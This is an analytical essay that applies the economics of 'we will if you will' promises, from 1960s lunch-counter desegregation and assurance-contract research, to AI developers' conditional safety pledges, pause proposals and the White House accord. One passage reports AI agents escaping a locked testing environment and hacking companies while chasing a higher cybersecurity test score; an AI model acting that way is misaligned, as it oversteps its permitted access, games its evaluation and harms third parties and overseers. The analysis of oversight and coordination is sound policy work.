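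None of these results shows whether joint settlements protected stores from losing customers. Biggs and Andrews counted a city as desegregated once stores there had opened their lunch counters to Black customers, whether one store had acted alone or twenty had acted together.

### Wright's paradox

Wright finds it paradoxical that profit-seeking businesses had to be forced to do something profitable. In his account, national chains came to prefer local settlements only after sit-ins and boycotts had caused heavy losses for long periods. One manager quoted in O’Connor said afterwards that if he had known how easy it would be, "I'd have been for it right from the start".

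Merchants had no easy way to find out beforehand whether desegregating would lose them customers. Wright (1999), in *The Civil Rights Revolution as Economic History*, compares the movement's success to the "unanticipated revolutions" studied by the economist Timur Kuran. Kuran argues that people hide their views while they believe most others disagree, so opinion can seem to change suddenly. A white customer who didn't mind sharing a lunch counter had little reason to tell the manager so in 1959.

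Some of the profit also depended on many businesses changing together. The Council's 1960 survey of convention facilities quotes several professional associations that would not meet where hotels discriminated against their Black members. One of them held conventions of 2,000 to 5,000 people or more, which the 120-room Peachtree Manor could not have won alone. Within a day of the 14 Atlanta hotels' announcement in June 1963, the city's convention bureau had secured three meetings with a total of 3,000 delegates. Dallas expected $8 million to $10 million in additional bookings. O'Connor's review gives a similar explanation for the South's faster growth after the civil-rights era. Wright attributes that growth mainly to business and political leaders being able to promote growth again once they had settled the worst racial conflicts.

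This helps explain the merchants' resistance. Desegregation enriched the region when every business took part, but a single store desegregating in 1960 would not necessarily have profited. Acting together could keep firms from losing customers to rivals and also bring in business that no single firm could have attracted. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required all the hotels, restaurants and lunch counters it covered to desegregate at the same time.

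### The comparison nobody has made

No study compares joint with solo desegregation while holding the city constant. Such a study would need weekly or monthly sales for individual stores, starting before any boycott, with lunch-counter sales listed separately. It would have to separate Black customers' spending from white customers', because new spending by Black customers can hide the loss of white diners. Sales from segregated competitors would also be needed to show whether lost customers went there or stopped eating downtown. Finally, some stores would have to have desegregated before the others for reasons unrelated to their expected losses, such as an order from a distant owner.

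Corpus Christi comes closest to a test, since one Woolworth's desegregated alone there and four competitors followed together sixteen months later. If the Woolworth's manager was right, his competitors' sales should not have risen after November 1958, and his own should not have rebounded after March 1960. Even so, the four competitors had watched Woolworth's serve Black customers for more than a year, so their experience would not show what happens when stores desegregate together in a city where none has gone first.

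## What makes a promise of the form "we will if you will" hold?

In May 1960 five of Knoxville's stores were ready to desegregate if two more joined them. The other two never answered, so the five did nothing. Economists have studied promises like theirs mainly as a way to pay for public goods, such as streetlights, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. A store that concedes is in a similar position to someone paying for a streetlight. In the first version of the ten-store example, it loses a net 4 units while its rivals gain 10.

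### Wasted effort and free-riding

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town on a plain that is about to flood. Only a dike at least six feet high will hold back the river. A resident who works on the dike when the others stay home loses 100 in wasted effort. When the others build it, he ends up with 900 if he helped and 950 if he didn't.

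He therefore has two reasons to stay home. If the others don't come, he wastes his effort, and if they do, he can free-ride, enjoying the protection without doing any of the work. Suppose the mayor announces an assurance contract, under which work will begin only if enough people gather at the town hall to finish the dike. A volunteer no longer risks losing 100, but he still does better by staying home if he expects the others to manage without him.

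If the mayor instead announces that work will begin only if everyone in town agrees to help, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal prevents the work and the town floods. The town can flood even if residents only fear that someone will refuse, because a resident who expects a refusal has no reason to go to the town hall and agree to help.

Southern merchants faced both an assurance problem and a free-rider problem. Some were afraid to desegregate first because they couldn't be sure others would follow. Others hoped to free-ride by staying segregated and picking up white customers from rivals who desegregated.

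### Refunds when a target is missed

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) shows that a refund can sometimes solve both problems. For example, neighbors might pledge money for a streetlight. A collector buys it if the pledges cover its cost and otherwise returns everyone's money.

Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbors values it at 0.6. Neither would buy it alone, but together they value it at 1.2, so it is worth buying. Neither has a good reason to pledge more than 0.6, since he might have to pay it. Each can work out that the other will pledge less than 0.6, so he must pledge more than 0.4 himself for them to have any chance of buying the light. Their pledges end up adding to exactly 1, such as 0.45 and 0.55. Bagnoli and Lipman prove a similar result for any number of neighbors.

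Each neighbor needs to know how much the light is worth to the other, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. A neighbor who has to guess may pledge less and gamble that the other will cover the difference. It is also stable for both to pledge nothing, because neither would pay the full price alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this outcome by assuming that nobody would pledge more than the light is worth to him, even by mistake. A merchant in 1960 who could only guess at his rivals' costs, and suspected them of stalling, could not have been so confident about them.

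Refunds work less well when people must also decide how much to provide. Suppose a second streetlight would cost another 1.3, and each neighbor values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. Both lights are worth buying. But to fund both, at least one neighbor must pledge 1.15 or more, and if he cuts his pledge by 1, he loses only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to him. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting pledges in rounds, one light at a time, and stopping when a round falls short. Merchants could have done something similar by opening lunch counters in one round and dining rooms in the next, with a separate threshold for each.

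### Five stores out of ten

In the version of the ten-store example where protesters can impose a fixed total of 80 units of cost on the holdouts, each store loses 8 units if all ten refuse. Suppose five stores each promise to concede if at least four others do. The promises take effect when the fifth store signs, and all five open their counters. Each of them then loses 7.6 units, slightly less than if all ten had refused.

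All 80 units now fall on the other five stores, 16 on each. Even with the customers won from the first five, each ends at −10.4. Any one of them would get −6.4 by conceding, so they concede too, and each concession increases the pressure on the stores still holding out. Once all ten have conceded, each ends at −2.

A store takes no risk by signing. If fewer than four others sign, it keeps its counter segregated and remains at −8. If exactly four others sign, its signature starts the process that takes every store to −2. If more than four others sign, the promise takes effect whether or not it signs, and it will soon want to concede anyway.

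Five is the lowest threshold that protects the stores that sign. With a threshold of four, each signatory would get −8.7 until a fifth store followed. That is worse than the original boycott, and any of the four could get −8.1 by withdrawing.

### Thresholds and vetoes

Requiring all ten stores to sign gives each one a veto. Suppose each store is 90 percent likely to sign, whatever the others do. All ten will sign about 35 percent of the time, but at least five will sign more than 99.9 percent of the time. A store that nobody is boycotting would refuse to sign. A store that wants the settlement could delay signing to demand a payment, because its signature is worth 6 units to each of the other nine.

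After the local drugstores refused, Knoxville's threshold of seven could be met only if every remaining store agreed, so either of the two undecided stores could stop the other five.

A low threshold can also encourage free-riding if holdouts are under little pressure. Suppose a court would enforce the promise and the boycott costs each holdout only 8 units, however many stores have conceded. If five stores sign, each ends at −7.6, while the five that stayed out end at −2.4, so every store would rather be one of those that stayed out. Similarly, in Tabarrok's model, when a contract needs fewer people than it is offered to, exactly the required number sign and the rest free-ride.

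The best threshold therefore depends on how holdouts fare once others concede. If their position gets steadily worse, the organizer can set a low threshold and expect the rest to follow. If holding out stays profitable, the organizer must either set a high threshold and risk a veto or find another way to pressure holdouts.

### Paying those who signed

Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, adds a payment from the organizer to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a person who can pledge $80 toward something worth $100 to him. He collects the organizer's payment if the others don't pledge, and gains $20 if they do and the project needs his pledge too.

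In the ten-store example with a fixed boycott cost of 8, suppose a civic group sets the threshold at ten and promises each signatory 1 unit if the deal fails. A store that signs ends at −7 instead of −8 if another store refuses, and at −2 instead of −8 if all the others sign. It should therefore sign regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. In theory, all ten then sign and the civic group pays nothing. Cato Unbound cites a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which these contracts increased the provision of public goods.

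However, the organizer has to know who would gain from the deal. If one of the ten stores faces no boycott, it will still refuse, and the civic group will owe 9 units to the others. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the contract that earns the organizer the most succeeds only half the time. The LessWrong forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly argues that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

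### Letting each participant name a condition

An organizer who doesn't know what participants want may also set the wrong threshold. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, proposes letting the participants set it themselves. Each says how many others must contribute before they will, and the mechanism chooses the largest group in which every member's condition is met. Suppose three people in a group of five each require two other contributors, a fourth requires four others, and the fifth always refuses. Only the first three then contribute.

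*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested conditional offers on 195 participants at Heidelberg University, most of them probably students. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, a player received 10 points and could keep them or put them into a project that paid 6 points to every member of the group. A contributor therefore lost a net 4 points and gave the other four players 24 between them. Some groups could make conditional offers, while others could only contribute or refuse.

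| What players knew | Groups with conditional offers / without | Contributions in last ten rounds, with conditional offers | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five benefited equally | 8 / 7 | 93% | 60% |
| Each player knew only whether he himself benefited | 12 / 12 | 81% | 53% |

The second row counts only players who benefited from the project, since each player had a 20 percent chance of getting nothing from it. In both settings, groups with and without conditional offers contributed at similar rates in the early rounds. The gap opened later, as contributions declined in the groups without conditional offers.

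The theory doesn't guarantee this success, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse. Reischmann expected players to avoid that outcome by learning to make cautious offers. If four people are already contributing, for example, each should insist on three other contributors, because anyone who asks for only two makes it easier for another to drop out. Only about half of the offers fitted the theory's description of a cautious improvement. Even so, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports that every stable outcome under the conditional rule was efficient, as the theory predicted, meaning that no player could have gained without another losing.

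The advantage was less clear when participants could choose how much to give. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022), players could offer to contribute a certain amount if the group's total reached a certain level. When players had complete information, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, and groups that could make conditional offers contributed significantly more than groups that couldn't, but the two kinds of group did equally well when information was incomplete. This makes the idea harder to apply to business rivals, who usually hide their costs from one another.

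In 2015 David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed a simpler rule for climate policy. Countries would agree on a common minimum price for carbon, rather than each choosing its own target, and each would adopt that price on condition that the others did. The payoffs in Reischmann's experiment show why a common commitment can help. Suppose players could offer any number of points and everyone then had to contribute the lowest offer. For each point added to the lowest offer, every player would give up one point and get back three, so everyone could safely offer all 10. But the least willing participant would decide how much everyone contributed. The climate proposal therefore included payments to poorer countries to win their support for a higher price.

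### Joining and staying

Making a promise conditional removes the risk of going first, but it does not by itself stop a firm from breaking the promise later. Whether the ten stores would keep their promise depends on how the boycott's cost falls on holdouts. If holdouts share the 80 units of boycott cost, even one of the first five stores would lose by closing its counter to Black customers again. If the boycott costs each holdout only 8 units, any store would gain 4 units by breaking its promise.

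The experiments provide little evidence about this temptation because a computer collected the points. A player could change his offer in the next round but could not promise to contribute and then keep his points. Tabarrok similarly assumes that somebody can enforce the contract. In Reischmann's groups with incomplete information, contributions fell sharply in the last rounds. When some players tried to free-ride on a cooperating group, the other members' conditions failed and the whole group stopped contributing. Firms in a real agreement could do the same if they expected it to end soon.

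One remedy is a promise that binds each firm only as long as enough others keep theirs. Suppose the ten stores' results are monthly, the boycott costs each holdout 8 units, and all ten stores have conceded. A store that secretly breaks its word gains 4 units a month until its rivals find out. If they then go back to segregation, its monthly result drops to −8, which is 6 worse than honoring the deal. Retaliation wipes out the store's gain within a month if the rivals find out after one month, but takes eight months if they find out after a year, when the gain has reached 48.

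A store could not easily break its promise in secret, because a Black customer could check by sitting down at the lunch counter and ordering. The other nine stores' threat to retaliate by resegregating is harder to believe, because doing so would bring the boycott back on them and take seats from Black customers who had kept their side of the agreement.

### Promises that cost nothing

A merchant might promise to desegregate if every restaurant in the county does so first. If he is sure that at least one restaurant will refuse, he can make the promise knowing he won't have to desegregate, and he can cite it whenever protesters ask why his counter is still closed to them. Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight has the same problem. A neighbor who values the light at 0.6 can safely pledge 0.9 if he is sure that the other neighbor will pledge nothing, because he will get his money back.

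A promise that requires no immediate action can still be useful if others might meet its condition. When three of Reischmann's five players are contributing, the other two can each offer to contribute if all four others do. The first offer doesn't change what anyone contributes. Once the second player makes the same offer, all five contribute and everyone is better off.

A firm's sincerity is easier to judge by asking whether its condition is achievable and whether the firm is trying to bring it about. The Knoxville druggists who said they could desegregate only if other eating places joined may have meant it or may have been stalling, and their words alone don't show which. Baltimore's Hecht-May wanted protesters to picket its competitors too, which a company that only wanted an excuse would probably not have done. The same questions apply to AI developers' conditional promises.

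### What a usable promise must state

Other firms can rely on a conditional promise only if it answers several questions in advance:

- Who counts? The promise should name the firms or give a test for identifying them, and say whether two branches of one company count as one or two.
- What is the threshold? It can be a number of firms or a share of the market. A share is safer when firms differ in size, since five small stores might sign while the largest keeps its counter segregated and takes their customers.
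- What triggers the promise? The firms need an event that all of them can observe and a date for acting on it. Knoxville's merchants, who had promised only to "consider" a plan, could let the May truce run out without breaking their word.
- How will anyone check compliance? The promise has to define the concession closely enough that a firm can't satisfy it with a token change, and give somebody the access needed to check.
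- Who decides disputes? In Knoxville nobody had the authority to settle what "consider" meant.
- How does it end? The promise should say when it expires, how much notice a firm must give before leaving, and whether one firm's defection releases the others. Under the Knoxville merchants' March offer, which let them suspend the trial if there was trouble, a few hecklers might have been enough to end it.

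## What have AI developers promised to do if their rivals do the same?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, and to start helping it. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The details of the arrangement would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

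OpenAI's promise depends on how far ahead a rival is, and it doesn't require the rival to slow down or make any other concession. If OpenAI kept its word, the rival would have one fewer competitor and could take more time over safety. But the charter names nobody besides OpenAI to judge whether the rival is safety-conscious or how close it is to AGI, and a company about to lose the race would have a strong reason to judge strictly.

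It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. In late June the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

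OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company warned that it might not adopt them unless other developers adopted similar ones.

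A Knoxville merchant who said "we will if you will" had not yet desegregated, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind have in effect said that they already have safeguards and may weaken them if their rivals don't have any. Such a clause could discourage a rival from skipping safeguards, since the rival would keep less of its advantage if OpenAI then relaxed its own rules. But one careless release is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, and if OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards, Google DeepMind would have more reason to do the same. OpenAI's extra conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

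### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Many readers took it as a promise to pause development, whatever its rivals did, if the company lacked the safeguards a more capable model would need. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it hadn't seemed sensible to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Chapel Hill restaurant owners made much the same argument in 1960 when they said they could do nothing individually.

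Anthropic had another reason to change its policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that level, which could have misled the public about the risk.

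Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old pledge had always been conditional. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself unconditionally. In the comments on his post, readers argued over what an earlier description of such commitments had meant. One thought it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless other groups are not also delaying".

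Anthropic's new policy starts with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with a long lead can pause for a while and still be ahead, so the condition exempts Anthropic when it would lose the most ground by pausing alone.

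In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. Of the companies' statements, this is the closest to the merchants' "we will if you will". But it is a forecast of what Anthropic would do, so the company could act otherwise without breaking a promise.

### A statement from the staff

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for its new capabilities.

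A week after that disclosure, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

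The page listed 1,171 signatories, including Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the number soon passed 1,200. They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it did not commit the companies to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

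### Amodei's three steps

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the staff, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not want to halt training or technical progress.

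His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

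Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies do the same. The essay calls on governments to make other frontier companies match this commitment. But limiting progress would require the whole industry to coordinate, so Amodei wanted other developers to join before he agreed to it. Some forms of coordination would need government support because of antitrust law. He thought a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

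Amodei also expected some firms to refuse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which is hostile to the plan, quotes him preferring regulation to voluntary agreement because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A law would bind holdouts directly, so the organizer would not have to choose a participation threshold.

The plan includes several levels of coordination with China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the easiest would be an agreement not to use AI for obviously dangerous purposes such as making biological weapons, and a speed limit on self-improving models would be much harder. The New Indian Express' opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a full pause as the highest level. The column argues that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China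 at the same time.

The column draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one version, which is close to an assurance game, both players would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so a conditional promise could help. In another version, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up. The column places Amodei's essay in this version because the essay proposes to hold China back with chip controls. In the model, however, the player behind stops sprinting only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear.

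### Who agreed, and to what

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also posted their agreement.

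Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join them. He said each company should make sure its own technology was safe, and that "significant liability" already gave developers a reason to do so, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings, saying people were "bringing up things that won't happen".

Most of this was endorsement. Altman said that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be and that this would be well worth it, but he didn't say how much slower or from when. Days earlier Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had written that the company would advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", which is not an agreement to stop. The only new step that two rivals promised that weekend was to let evaluators in, and OpenAI promised it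 after Anthropic had gone first.

Executives also had commercial reasons to sound cautious. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $2 trillion. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, said that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for its credibility on safety and that the essay reinforced that credibility. Amodei may still be sincere, but his words are weaker evidence of that than an act that costs Anthropic money.

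### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices.

The signatories met administration officials on December 3 and set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by the end of December the companies are each to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, and to announce how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to other systems. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by that date.

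Like the merchants' settlements, this agreement has a convener, a closed list of firms and common dates. Meta signed it even though Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, probably because the commitments are about supervision and the milestones don't require a company to train or release anything more slowly. A developer has to pay for an auditor, but hiring one doesn't carry the risk of losing to rivals that delaying a model does.

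### Delays and limits in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in November, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had by then begun working with evaluators. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also took steps that didn't depend on its rivals. It postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began an experimental 14-day wait after training each new model. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research into the capabilities of the next one. The law Amodei proposed would set this kind of wait at 60 to 90 days.

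These are the most concrete slowdowns in the sequence, and Anthropic made them alone. In terms of the ten-store example, it judged that it could bear what it would lose to rivals during a six-week delay. That judgment is little evidence of whether it could bear a year's delay.

Developers have found it hard to fully keep their promise to admit evaluators. Mowshowitz observed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they were admitting evaluators but not giving them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

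Pachocki proposed something closer to a joint commitment the same month. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, developers would commit not to cross common limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply.

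### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had worked out a fuller scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers, or evaluators working for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
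4. Researchers analyze the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Suppose one of five developers finds that its new model can give a novice real help in making a pathogen. If it stops alone, the other four may reach the same capability a few months later and take its customers. Under the scheme, the other four also stop related work, so the first developer loses less by admitting what it found. Anthropic's old policy gave a company an incentive not to find the danger, because finding it would mean a costly pause. The scheme reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it, because a pause still delays everyone's revenue.

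Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The shared auditor seems particularly useful, since a developer could no longer avoid a pause by testing its own model leniently. However, one organization's mistake would then harm the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

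### Is a conditional demand easier to grant?

Some protesters have asked for a conditional promise rather than an immediate stop. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major developers agreed to do the same. Team Human, a campaign launched in 2026, demands an international agreement to slow AI.

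Other activists want companies to stop even if their rivals don't, a position called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander favors a global pause and has criticized campaigners who demand mainly or only a unilateral stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He thought the practical differences between the two positions were smaller than they looked.

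According to Luders, a company is more likely to give way when conceding costs it little, and a conditional promise costs much less than stopping. Hassabis could have granted Trazzi's demand without delaying any model. But protesters would also have gained much less than from a stop. An executive who is sure that one major developer will refuse can safely promise to halt if all of them agree, like the merchant who promises to concede once every restaurant in the county has.

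The promise is more useful if several companies make it. Each company that does so leaves one fewer rival that might refuse, and an executive who won't make the promise has to explain why, since he can no longer blame the competition. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer this kind of question about what he would do if his rivals did the same. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits and because he believes that developers can build it safely. If China and every other developer paused too, only the first of these reasons would go away, and everyone would still lose from the delay in benefits.

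Mowshowitz therefore asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Answering yes would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in June. If he answered no, it would mean rivals were never the main obstacle, at least to a full pause, and protesters should argue with him about the benefits and safety of AI instead.

### What the promises leave open

The table lists the terms of promises and proposals that depend on what other developers do, along with the accord's milestones. A dash means that nobody has specified the term.

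| Promise or proposal | Trigger | Firms that count | How many | Who checks | Who decides disputes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Rival close to AGI | Any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | One | — | — | — |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Any frontier developer | One | OpenAI | OpenAI | — |
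| Google DeepMind's framework | Others don't adopt similar safeguards | Developers across the field | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's June statement | Others verifiably slow or pause | — | — | — | — | — |
| Accord milestones | Fixed dates | Six signatories | — | External auditors and board committees | — | — |
| Pachocki's common limits | A limit not yet set | AI developers | — | — | — | When monitoring reaches a milestone |
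| Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | Any participant's model fails the tests | Participants | One failed model | The auditor | — | When models meet safety thresholds |

Developers have said little about who would settle disputes. OpenAI is the only judge anyone has named, and it would be judging its own case. Developers could disagree over what "pause" means, as Knoxville's negotiators did over "consider". For example, a rival might stop training new models but keep improving its existing one.

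Anthropic's June statement has the most gaps, although other developers could act on it most directly. It does not say how many "others" must do the same. If it means every frontier developer in the world, a single Chinese company could prevent the condition from being met. If it means the five largest American developers, Meta could prevent it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have all endorsed a slower pace, so a threshold of four, counting Anthropic, looks the easiest to reach. It would protect the four only if Meta and the Chinese developers could not take much of their business or technical lead while they slowed down.

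## Which costs of slowing down would a joint commitment remove for an AI developer?

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI slowed down together while Meta and the Chinese developers carried on, each of the four would lose some business to the firms outside the agreement. Each would also suffer losses that benefited no rival. The table sorts a developer's losses from slowing down.

| What it gives up | If it slows alone | If every developer slows |
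|---|---|---|
| Customers | Some switch to a rival's better model | They have no faster rival to switch to |
| Technical lead | Rivals catch up or pull ahead | Positions stay roughly the same |
| Staff | Some researchers leave for faster rivals | A few may leave the field |
| Investor confidence | Investors prefer faster rivals | Investors may prefer other industries |
| Computing capacity | Chips bought for research may stand idle | The same |
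| Revenue from new models | It arrives later | It arrives later, but existing models sell for longer |

If a developer slows down alone, any customers, staff or technical lead it loses go mostly to rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why the loss could last. The first company to develop a technology can get scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do, and its customers may find it costly to switch later. But slowing down could help a developer keep staff, since more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers have asked for the means to slow down.

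It is less clear whether a joint commitment would protect investor confidence. If all developers slowed, disappointed investors would have no faster one to switch to, but they could still move their money out of AI. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. OpenAI seems to take pressure from investors seriously. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in September that the company would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

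Idle chips would be a loss for every developer, but slowing research need not leave many idle. A developer can use its chips to serve customers or to make its models safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring the company introduced that summer takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But if every developer moved its chips from research to serving customers at once, the extra supply might push prices down.

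Developers would also share the loss from delayed revenue, but a joint delay softens it because each company's existing model stays competitive for longer and the company can put off paying for the next one. Customers would bear some of the cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, four subscribers to AI services have sued the four companies, claiming that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

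### The race to the bottom

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI, argue that competition can make companies less careful than any of them would like. When several companies are racing to build similar systems, one may cut its testing to move faster. The others are then more likely to finish behind it, so they cut their testing too. If they all cut by the same amount, they end up in much the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

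*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions and that split a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. If a careless team works three times as fast as a cautious one, it takes three quarters of the market. Two cautious teams get half each, as two careless ones would, so in this model they lose no market share by being cautious together.

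How much a firm minds losing also matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each firm can lower its safety to improve its chance of winning. The model includes a measure of "enmity" between competitors. At zero enmity, a firm values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, so it gains nothing by taking risks to win. At full enmity, the firm places no value on a rival's victory.

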